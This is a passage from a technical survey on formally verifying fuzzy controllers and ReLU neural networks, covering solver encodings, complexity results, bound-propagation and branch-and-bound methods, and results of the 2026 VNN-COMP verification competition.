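Murphi can also call external functions written in C, so engineers can reuse an existing simulator, including the controller's own code. They don't have to translate the rules into logic, and the controller doesn't need triangular membership functions or a polynomial form. The search checks what the code computes, including its rounding.

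Engineers had previously checked fuzzy controllers with cell-to-cell mapping, which divides the whole state space into cells and records which cell leads to which. Intrigila and colleagues report that Murphi explores far more states but reveals less about the system's global dynamics. A cell map can show which regions lead to which resting point, whereas Murphi searches only the states reachable from the chosen starting states.

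In 2009 members of the group extended the method to robustness, a controller's ability to keep performing well despite disturbances or changes in the plant's parameters. They compared two fuzzy controllers for an inverted pendulum on a moving cart. They described the method as nearly automatic for a given controller and plant, and more precise than cell mapping. *Automatic Generation of Optimal Controllers Through Model Checking Techniques*, by Della Penna, Magazzeni and colleagues, also uses this kind of search to generate controllers for nonlinear systems.

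Because of rounding, the result is no longer a proof about the continuous plant. Suppose the controller runs 100 times a second and the rod is tipping at 0.04 radians per second. In one step the angle changes by 0.0004 radians, which rounds to zero at a precision of 0.001. If the torque nearly balances gravity, the change in the rate also rounds to zero. The search then records a motionless rod and finds no new states, while the real rod keeps tipping. Rounding can also push a state over a limit that the real system never crosses. An exhaustive search can therefore miss real violations and report false ones.

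Repeating the search at a finer precision helps test the result. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) did this in another field, the security of communication protocols, using a modified Murphi combined with fuzzy operations written in C++. Two precision settings gave the same verdict and the same number of explored states. This agreement makes it less likely that a rounding error caused the verdict, but a violation could still lie between the states that both searches visited.

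To get a proof, the search would have to work with whole cells. For each cell, it would compute an over-approximation of the states the plant could reach in one step, then continue from every cell that this set touches.

### Controllers trained by genetic algorithms

The pendulum's controller uses two measurements and one table. In *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020) checked a larger controller, which steers a drone through a virtual corridor while it collects targets. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), which the researchers approved, describes the design. Five distance sensors, or "whiskers", at the drone's front and sides measure the distance to the corridor's walls. The controller is a genetic fuzzy tree, a network of small rule bases that a genetic algorithm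 trains by trial and error in simulation.

The team checked four requirements:

- At its minimum or maximum speed, the drone never receives a command beyond its capabilities.
- It does not start a turn when the front whisker shows too little room for one.
- It turns away from a wall when a side whisker measures less than 50 metres.
- It keeps flying level when it is already flying straight along the middle of a straight corridor.

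Research Outreach reports that the trained controller violated several of the four requirements, even though it had performed well in simulation. The team could prove that it met others.

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, later repaired a controller of this type that commands a small squad in the video game StarCraft II. The genetic algorithm trained it over 9,000 simulated battles. Its 150 rules are divided among several linked or separate rule bases, whereas a single rule base for all its inputs and outputs would have needed about 39 million. However, linking rule bases makes the solver's task harder. If two outputs of the form derived for the pendulum feed a third rule base, the result can contain products of four measurements.

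The trained controller met one of four safety requirements and violated the other three. One of the violated requirements was that a medical aircraft must give a soldier very low priority, below 0.25, if the soldier is nearly unhurt and not under attack. The model checker JKind found a case with full health, no attack and a priority of 0.3. Only one rule applies in that case, so the fault lay in a single table entry, which Ernest, Arnett and Phillips changed from "low" to "very low".

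The other two violations concerned a tank whose shells can hit friendly soldiers. Its three linked rule bases could be repaired in several ways. For the milder requirement, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips lowered the output values of the rule base that rates how safe a shot is. The stricter requirement forbade any shot that would harm a friendly unit. JKind proved that a repaired version satisfied this requirement, but in a test battle the tank held its fire while the enemy killed the soldiers, and the mission failed.

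The proofs cover every input to the rule bases but leave out the game's dynamics. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips note that a model of movement and damage would let them check whether the squad could ever lose a unit, but that this would be much harder to verify. The drone's requirements are also open-loop properties, so proving that it never leaves the corridor would require equations for its flight.

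## Writing a neural network as a formula, and how large the formula becomes

Arnett and colleagues had to restrict the design of their pendulum controller before they could write it as 36 polynomials. A network of ReLUs needs no such restrictions. Each unit receives a weighted sum z and outputs either z or 0, so its output y satisfies

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Everything else in the network is a weighted sum, which is already a linear equation. For the toy cruise controller, let u = 0.5v − 0.1d + 1, where d is the gap and v the closing speed. The first unit receives u and the second −u, so the whole network becomes three conditions:

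- (u ≥ 0 and z₁ = u) or (u ≤ 0 and z₁ = 0)
- (u ≤ 0 and z₂ = −u) or (u ≥ 0 and z₂ = 0)
- braking = 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.1

To check a requirement, one adds the permitted gaps and speeds and the negated requirement to the formula, as for a rule base. The formula is exact if the network computes with real numbers. It contains no products of unknowns, so its arithmetic is simpler than that of the fuzzy models with the product t-norm, which often timed out in QAlloy-F.

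### Encodings for two kinds of solver

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the encoding in two forms. For an SMT solver, a ReLU is an if-then-else expression: y equals z if z ≥ 0, and otherwise y equals 0. Mixed-integer optimisers have no "or", so the other form uses an unknown b, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M. Slightly condensed, it reads

y ≥ 0, y ≤ Mb, z ≤ Mb, −M(1 − b) ≤ z − y ≤ M(1 − b).

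If b is 1, the last condition forces y to equal z. If b is 0, the others force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0.

If the constant M is too small, a solver can report a false requirement as proved. Suppose the toy network is encoded with M = 10. A car 5 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second has u = 10.5, which breaks the condition z ≤ Mb whether b is 0 or 1. The formula then has no solution for this car, so a solver would report any requirement on its braking as proved. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) notes that large enough constants are guaranteed to exist only if the requirement bounds every input. The if-then-else form doesn't need these constants.

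Both forms extend to any activation function made of straight pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) covers networks with unit steps and "hard" sigmoids, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the ReLU encoding to convolutional networks. The forms do not directly cover smooth activation functions such as the ordinary sigmoid. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method that approximated each sigmoid with straight pieces and refined them whenever the solver returned a false counterexample, but it handled networks of at most 20 hidden units.

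### The worst case

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output that meet given linear conditions is NP-complete. A correct "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the answer in time polynomial in the size of the network. Such an algorithm could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

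Their proof turns a logical puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The last unit adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if all of them hold.

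Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof must exclude the values in between. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange report that this step is flawed. At x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which the requirement allows. If every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, which is enough to give the clause the value 1. Every 3-SAT formula would then appear satisfiable, even those with no solution. Requiring the expression to equal ε exactly leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

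Katz and colleagues' argument that a "yes" answer is quick to check also had a gap. They proposed the input itself as the proof, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active (passing on their sum) and which are inactive (giving 0). Fixing these states leaves only linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time.

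This repair shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many weights the network has. Sälzer and Lange prove that without such a limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

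Checking fuzzy models that use Łukasiewicz operators is NP-hard too, because they can express any 3-SAT puzzle. The expression for a clause equals min(1, q₁ + q₂ + q₃), which is the Łukasiewicz "or" of three degrees, and 1 − x is the usual fuzzy "not". Requiring "x and x" to equal x under the Łukasiewicz t-norm forces the degree x to be 0 or 1.

### A grid and a network with five inputs

NP-completeness describes the worst case for problems of growing size and does not give the size of any particular formula. A fairer comparison uses a fuzzy controller and a network with the same number of inputs.

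The usual example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Its original lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total, and its five outputs are one score for each possible advisory.

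For comparison, a fuzzy controller built like the pendulum's, with five inputs and seven words for each, has 7⁵ = 16,807 rules in a full table. The peaks of its membership functions divide the input space into 6⁵ = 7,776 cells. In each cell 32 rules apply (2⁵), so the output is a polynomial with 32 coefficients, whose highest-degree term multiplies all five measurements together.

| | Fuzzy grid | One ACAS Xu network |
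|---|---|---|
| Numbers that define it | 16,807 rule outputs and 35 peaks | 13,305 weights and constants |
| Pieces | 7,776 cells | at most 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns |
| Shape of a piece | box with 10 faces | polytope with up to 300 faces, plus the limits on the inputs |
| Each output within a piece | polynomial with 32 coefficients | linear, with 6 coefficients |

An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active, so the network's 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2·10⁹⁰. Yet the network takes slightly fewer numbers to write down than the grid, and it produces five outputs instead of one. The two formulas are therefore similar in length, but the grid lists its cases one by one, whereas a solver has to work out the network's cases from combinations of 300 choices.

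### How many patterns occur

Most of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns are impossible. In the toy network, for example, one unit receives u and the other −u, so exactly one of them is active except on the line u = 0. All other inputs produce only two of the four patterns.

Geometry gives a much lower limit for ACAS Xu. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat surface in the five-dimensional input space. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies a 1975 formula by Zaslavsky for the largest number of regions that such surfaces can create. For 50 surfaces in five dimensions, it gives

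1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

Within each of these regions the first layer is linear, so the second layer's ReLUs also switch along flat surfaces and can divide the region into at most 2,369,936 parts. Repeating this for six layers gives at most about 1.8·10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2·10⁹⁰ but still too many to list.

A formula by Pascanu and colleagues, given in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), implies that a network of this shape with suitable weights has at least 2.4·10¹¹ regions. Both figures concern the maximum for the architecture, but a verifier needs the number for one set of trained weights. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes finding that number as the more challenging problem. Some researchers count only the regions along a line or a plane through the input space. Others sample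 inputs and record the patterns that occur, which gives only a lower bound.

Counting every region requires a systematic search. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), several algorithms start in one region and visit all its neighbours in turn. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) does this by flipping one ReLU at a time in the current pattern and using linear programming to test whether any input produces the new pattern. The search covered the input ranges of three ACAS Xu safety properties. For two of them, whenever a network violated the property, the search found a violation in the first region it visited. For the third, it visited up to about 10,000 regions before finding a violation in most of the violating networks.

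*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports a complete enumeration for all 45 networks within the input ranges of four properties. The number of pieces stayed far below the theoretical maximum because the switching surface of a ReLU often misses the piece that the algorithm is processing. The same method gave counts for several other networks:

| Inputs | ReLUs | Pieces found |
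|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 4,339 |
| 2 | 500 | 16,760 |
| 3 | 3,057 | 462,833 |
| 3 | 3,822 | 236,062 |

The two networks with 500 ReLUs have a single hidden layer, so Zaslavsky's formula gives a maximum of 125,251 regions for each. Their true counts may be even lower than those in the table because the algorithm first cut the input range into 1,024 parts, which may have split some regions. The last two rows show that a larger network can have fewer pieces.

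For ACAS Xu, the small numbers also reflect small input ranges. One property concerns an aircraft directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. It covers about one forty-millionth of the network's input space by volume, and the enumeration took 511 seconds for all 45 networks. Another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, covers about one five-thousandth of the space and took 31,312 seconds, nearly nine hours. Neither result gives the number of regions in the whole space. Running time also depends on the implementation. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, exact analysis of three ACAS Xu networks hit a 48-hour limit on a property that the face-lattice method settled for all 45.

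A solver does not have to visit every region. Katz and colleagues split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. For the aircraft directly ahead, they proved the property for 42 networks using 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network.

### What another input costs

Adding a sixth input with seven words to the fuzzy grid raises the number of rules from 16,807 to 117,649 and gives the polynomial in each cell 64 coefficients. An ACAS Xu network would need only 50 more weights and no more ReLUs. However, the extra dimension allows more activation patterns, raising the limit for a single layer from about 2.4 million regions to 18.3 million.

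A full fuzzy grid becomes impossible with many inputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* also tests a network with 60 ReLUs and about 32,000 weights that reads handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. A fuzzy grid with only two words per pixel would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rules, or about 10²³⁶. The network's formula is small, but the search can still be long. For some images, the algorithm visited more than 10,000 regions before it found a slightly altered image that the network misread. Li and colleagues write that SMT and mixed-integer methods typically scale poorly for neural controllers, and that mixed-integer methods suit only relatively shallow networks with piecewise-linear activations.

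The grid needs many rules, but it makes some proofs very easy. Within a cell, the output is linear in any one of the five measurements when the other four are held constant. Over any box of inputs, the output therefore reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the parts into which the cells divide the box. There are at most 16,807 such corners, so an engineer can prove the output's limits for the whole box by computing the output at each one.

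A ReLU network also reaches its extremes at the corners of its regions, but the verifier must first find those regions. The grid loses its advantage when the requirement includes the plant, as in the Lyapunov test for the pendulum.

### Fuzzy controllers that resist encoding

The comparison so far depends on triangular membership functions and a weighted average. Many fuzzy controllers instead use Gaussian membership functions, which have the form exp(−(x − c)²/(2σ²)), where c is the centre and σ the width. Solvers for polynomial arithmetic cannot handle exponentials exactly. A Gaussian also never reaches 0, so every rule applies to every input and there are no cells to check one at a time. With five inputs and seven words each, the output is a single fraction with 16,807 exponential terms in the numerator and as many in the denominator.

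Defuzzification by the centre of gravity causes a milder problem. Cutting off a triangle of base w and height 1 at the rule's strength h leaves an area of wh(1 − h/2). The centre of gravity of the merged shape is a ratio N/D of integrals over such pieces, with further cases where the pieces overlap. A solver can still handle this ratio, because N/D ≤ c is equivalent to N ≤ cD when D is positive, but the polynomials have a higher degree. Arnett and colleagues chose the weighted average of centre points partly to avoid this problem.

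Some fuzzy systems *are* neural networks. A radial-basis network has hidden units that respond most strongly to inputs near a centre. With Gaussian membership functions of equal width and the product t-norm, the strength of a rule with two inputs is

exp(−(x₁ − c₁)²/(2σ²)) · exp(−(x₂ − c₂)²/(2σ²)) = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²]/(2σ²)).

The right-hand side is the response of a radial-basis unit centred at (c₁, c₂). If each fuzzy rule outputs a constant and the network divides its weighted sum by the total response of its units, the fuzzy controller and the network compute the same function, so verifying one is the same problem as verifying the other. Jang and Sun described this equivalence in 1993. In the same year, Jang introduced ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which arranges the steps of a Takagi-Sugeno controller as the layers of a network so that a program can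 train the membership functions and rule outputs on data.

ReLU networks overlap with fuzzy systems as well. The heater's membership function for "warm", which rises from 5 to 20 °C and falls from 30 to 40 °C, is a combination of four ReLUs:

warm(T) = [max(0, T − 5) − max(0, T − 20)]/15 − [max(0, T − 30) − max(0, T − 40)]/10.

The minimum t-norm needs only one, since min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

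### Learned rules that stay encodable

The engine-wear model in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* shows how far a designer can reduce the number of rules while keeping an exact encoding. A single table for its 13 sensors, with three words for each, would need 3¹³ = 1,594,323 rules, while the tree has 411. Ten small rule bases each use 27 rules to estimate the health of an engine part from three sensors. Further levels combine these estimates into damage values and finally into the number of flights left.

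Training set most of the model's parameters from data, but the designers constrained it. The membership degrees had to sum to 1, and each table in the upper levels had to be built by adding up non-negative increments, so more damage can never increase the predicted life, whatever values training finds. These constraints make the tree's four candidate properties plausible, but nobody has yet checked them with a solver.

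Stacking the rule bases reduces the number of rules but makes the formula more complicated. Each of the ten health estimates can fall into one of four ranges of the damage map, which allows up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. When one level multiplies the outputs of the level before it, the formula can also gain terms that contain a product of 15 measurements. Stacked rule bases create the same nested cases as stacked layers of ReLUs, but the arithmetic inside each case is harder.

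The paper contrasts the tree with an unconstrained network of a million parameters, for which it claims such proofs are impossible. That claim is too strong for ReLU networks, which have an exact encoding at any size. The obstacle is search time. The closest neural model in the paper's comparison has only 10,631 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Its average error was 8.2 flights, against 11.5 for the tree, although the two used different features and treated long lifetimes differently.

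The difficulty therefore comes from the representation rather than from learning itself. Genetic algorithms tuned the pendulum controller, yet it still became 36 short polynomials. Katz and colleagues chose simple weights by hand for the networks in the NP-hardness proof. Learning contributes indirectly, because it lets engineers build controllers with hundreds of ReLUs, which nobody would write by hand, and ordinary training does nothing to limit the number of activation patterns.

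## How solvers prove properties of a network

QAlloy-F and the pendulum study both use general SMT solvers. On a network with 300 ReLUs, such a solver may have to try a vast number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, partly because it receives the constraints as a flat list and does not use their layered structure.

Specialised verifiers use the layers to calculate the range of sums that each ReLU can receive, starting from the permitted inputs and working forward one layer at a time. If the range contains no negative numbers, the ReLU always outputs the sum unchanged, and if it contains no positive numbers, the ReLU always outputs 0. Both kinds of ReLU are *stable*, so the verifier has to consider two cases only for unstable ReLUs, whose ranges include both negative and positive numbers.

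Scaling also depends on hardware. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of SMT and mixed-integer methods to their limited use of graphics processors (GPUs) and parallel computation. Shen and Chou (2026) make a similar point about early network verifiers in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. Range calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once.

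### Interval bounds

Suppose a very small network replaces the heater's rule base. Its input t is the scaled temperature, from 0.5 (15 °C) to 1 (50 °C), and its output is the power p:

a = max(0, t − 0.5),
b = max(0, t − 0.6),
p = 0.2 + a − b.

The requirement is again that p must not exceed 0.5, and it holds easily. The power rises from 0.2 at t = 0.5 to 0.3 at t = 0.6, then stays there because a and b grow at the same rate.

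The simplest way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. Here a lies between 0 and 0.5, and b between 0 and 0.4, so p is at most 0.2 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.7. This bound is sound because, as *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) proves, if each step of a calculation encloses all its possible results, so does the whole chain. But 0.7 is above the limit, so the bound doesn't prove that p stays within it.

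The power could reach 0.7 only if a were 0.5 and b were 0 at the same time. But a is 0.5 only at t = 1, and b is 0 only up to t = 0.6. Interval arithmetic loses the information that both depend on the same t.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in its input. For a ReLU whose sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, Li and colleagues give the bounds

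αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its kink.

In the example, a is stable, since t − 0.5 is never negative, so a equals t − 0.5 exactly. The other ReLU is unstable because t − 0.6 ranges from −0.1 to 0.4. Since the network subtracts b, an upper bound on p needs a lower bound on b:

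p ≤ 0.2 + (t − 0.5) − α(t − 0.6).

The right-hand side is largest at t = 1, where it equals 0.7 − 0.4α. The choice of α decides whether the proof succeeds:

| Slope α | Lower bound on b | Resulting bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5(t − 0.6) | 0.5 |
| 1 | t − 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a slope of α = 0, the relaxation is no better than interval bounds, and with α = 1 it gives the true maximum. Any slope of 0.5 or more is enough to prove the requirement.

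A verifier can find a good slope with gradient methods, which are also used to train networks. Here the bound falls as α grows, so the optimiser moves α to 1. In a larger network, every unstable ReLU has its own slope, and the verifier adjusts them together. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

For a network with several layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. It needs the range of each ReLU's sum beforehand, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the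 part of the network before that ReLU. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

A solver can also compute linear bounds forwards, from the inputs to the output. Shen and Chou explain that this method relaxes each layer without considering later layers, so the errors accumulate. Computing the bounds backwards often makes them much tighter, but takes moderately more computation.

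### Branch and bound

Sometimes no choice of slopes is enough. Let the temperature range start at t = 0 (−20 °C) instead of 0.5. Both ReLUs are now unstable, and the upper line for a is 0.5t, which gives

p ≤ 0.2 + 0.5t − α(t − 0.6).

This is 0.2 + 0.6α at t = 0 and 0.7 − 0.4α at t = 1. The tightest bound is 0.5, at α = 0.5, which only just meets the limit. If the limit were 0.4, the relaxation would fail at every slope, although the true maximum is 0.3. Splitting the range at t = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, a and b are both 0 and p is 0.2. Above 0.5, the earlier calculation applies and gives 0.3.

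Branch and bound turns this idea into an algorithm. In the version that Li and colleagues describe for control problems, the verifier works as follows:

1. Look for a counterexample. Start from many permitted inputs and repeatedly move each one in the direction that brings it closer to a violation. If one violates the requirement, report it and stop.
2. Compute linear bounds for the whole input range. If they prove the requirement, stop.
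3. Split every unproved part of the range in two and compute bounds for each half.
4. Discard the halves for which the bounds prove the requirement, and search the others for counterexamples.
5. Return to step 3 until no part is left, which proves the requirement, or until time runs out, which leaves the answer unknown.

Applied to the original range with a split at t = 0.6, the method needs no slopes at all. Below 0.6, b is 0 and p equals t − 0.3, which is at most 0.3. Above 0.6, b equals t − 0.6, so

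p = 0.2 + (t − 0.5) − (t − 0.6) = 0.3.

This works because the verifier keeps the exact linear expressions, in which t cancels. With intervals, the part above 0.6 still gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.7. Splitting it further lowers the bound slowly, since a part of width w above 0.6 has an interval bound of 0.3 + w. Two parts of width 0.2 prove that p is at most 0.5, but it takes 400 parts to come within 0.001 of the true maximum. The number of parts multiplies with each additional input.

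The choice of which input to split matters for the same reason. The simplest rule is to halve the widest input range. Li and colleagues usually multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halve the range of the input with the largest product, because that input contributes most to the uncertainty.

Halving input ranges works well for controllers that take only a few measurements. For an image with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, with one branch assuming it is active and the other assuming it is inactive. Splitting on ReLUs is complete, because a finite number of splits leaves only linear problems. Halving input ranges is guaranteed to finish only if the requirement holds or fails by some margin.

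### Alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou

Li and colleagues' tutorial uses the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. The alpha stands for the adjustable slopes, and the beta for a method of including the assumptions about split ReLUs in the bounds. The verifier accepts any function written as a computation graph, a network of elementary steps such as additions, sines, divisions and ReLUs. A user can therefore enter a whole closed-loop expression, with plant, controller and Lyapunov function, as one function. The inputs must form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each. The requirement can combine inequalities with "and" and "or".

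The solver returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown". It can also return the bounds themselves, as numbers or as linear expressions. Splitting makes the solver complete for ReLU networks in principle, but in practice a time limit ends the search. On a GPU, it can process tens of thousands of parts of the input range at once.

Marabou is closer to the SMT tradition. It began as a new implementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version. Users can load a network and a requirement from standard files or add constraints one by one in Python. One team used the second method to encode Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, and checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. This was impossible for most of the job profiles the team examined but possible for some.

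Marabou's core procedure is sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints. At each stage, it takes values that satisfy a relaxed, linear version of the problem and adds up how far they violate the ReLU equations. It then tries to reduce this total to zero, which would solve the original problem. If that fails, it splits on the ReLU that influences the total most. For sigmoid and tanh functions, it refines linear approximations step by step.

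If a solution exists, Marabou returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, it can produce a proof that a separate program checks. For the two-ReLU network with t from 0.5 to 1, such a proof could be a tree with one split and two leaves. In the leaf where b is inactive, t ≤ 0.6 and p = t − 0.3 give p ≤ 0.3, which contradicts p > 0.5. In the leaf where b is active, p = 0.3, which also contradicts p > 0.5. Not every mode supports these proofs, and in 2024 the parallel mode did not.

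The two designs have partly converged. Marabou now runs a backward bound calculation like alpha-beta-CROWN's each time its search reaches a new state and uses the results to rule out cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN can pass smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver after tightening the ranges of their ReLUs.

### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on a shared set of networks and requirements. In 2025, 8 teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, 13 tools took part, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Marabou, which came second in 2023 and scored highest among the tools that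 used only CPUs, did not take part.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%) by either proving the requirement or finding a counterexample. It solved all the sentence classification instances, which made up almost a third of the total, and 91% of the rest. Vibecheck, which its team wrote in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, came second with 92% of all instances. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

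These shares depend on time limits and tuning. Each benchmark had a fixed time limit per instance, about two minutes for ACAS Xu, and teams could tune their tools to the benchmarks.

Four of the regular benchmarks concern control. The last column of the table shows results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with optimised slopes but never splits.

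| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Alpha-beta-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 49% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% | 50% |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 100% | 25% |
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% | 0% |

SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu requirements that hold and none of the six safety certificates that hold. Linear bounds alone are thus enough for some control problems, but many others need splitting.

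The best tools now solve the ACAS Xu benchmark easily. Three solved all 186 instances, and many proofs took about two seconds. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The tools' results differed more on the Lyapunov benchmark than on any other control benchmark, although its network is tiny. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance, NNV solved 11%, PyRAT 10%, and the remaining tools none. Alpha-beta-CROWN's team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller with a method that uses branch and bound, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools perform on controllers trained without verification in mind. The plant is also a small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's equations.

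The extended track contained 50 instances for a nonlinear adaptive cruise control. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 50, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled 49. Alpha-beta-CROWN reported 16 counterexamples and the other two reported 17 each, so the tools disagree on at least one instance. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the requirement only within a small rounding tolerance. In another extended benchmark, on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample in all 50 instances.

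### Networks that remain hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change. It solved 61.5% of the instances for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers multiply computed values by each other and use smooth functions such as softmax, so straight-line bounds introduce errors in many more places than in a ReLU network.

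One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer instances. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declares properties proved might not lose points there. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights were harder still. No tool proved any of the 45 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain unresolved. These networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. A straight-line bound across the jump is very loose, and gradients can't guide the search because the function is flat everywhere else.

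A third difficult group consists of convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 63% of these instances. The benchmark's designer exaggerated the difficulty on purpose by including 18 instances, out of 60, that alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. It had timed out on 5% of the full set of 60,000 instances from which they came.

Unstable ReLUs explain part of the variation. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes properties harder to prove. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and NNV 48%. A small network can be manageable even if it is designed to be hard. Four tools solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks.

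### Fuzzy controllers with many inputs

These methods do not require a neural network. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports minimum, maximum, multiplication, division and the exponential function, which together cover the fuzzy controllers described so far. It could accept a controller with Gaussian membership functions, which polynomial solvers cannot handle exactly.

For a product xy, Li and colleagues use four straight-line bounds called McCormick envelopes. If x and y are degrees between 0 and 1, these bounds reduce to

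max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y).

The left side is the Łukasiewicz t-norm and the right side is the minimum, so the product t-norm, which caused so many timeouts in QAlloy-F, lies between the two t-norms that were easy to solve. For degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6, and the product is 0.42. Splitting the ranges closes the gap quickly. The largest error on each side is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides that error by four.

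The way a controller is written affects the bounds. Suppose four rules apply in a cell like the pendulum's, with strengths (1 − s)(1 − t), s(1 − t), (1 − s)t and st, and all four command braking of 3 m/s². The strengths add up to 1, so the controller brakes at exactly 3 m/s². But if the verifier bounds each strength separately, its bounds allow each to be as high as 0.5 in the middle of the cell, and the bound on the braking is at least 6 m/s². If the controller is written as a polynomial in s and t, the coefficient of st is zero and the bound is exact.

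The size of a full rule table remains an obstacle. With seven words per input, eight inputs need 5.8 million rules. Training the rules does not by itself shrink a full table, although *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) presents ANFIS as a way to handle more inputs.

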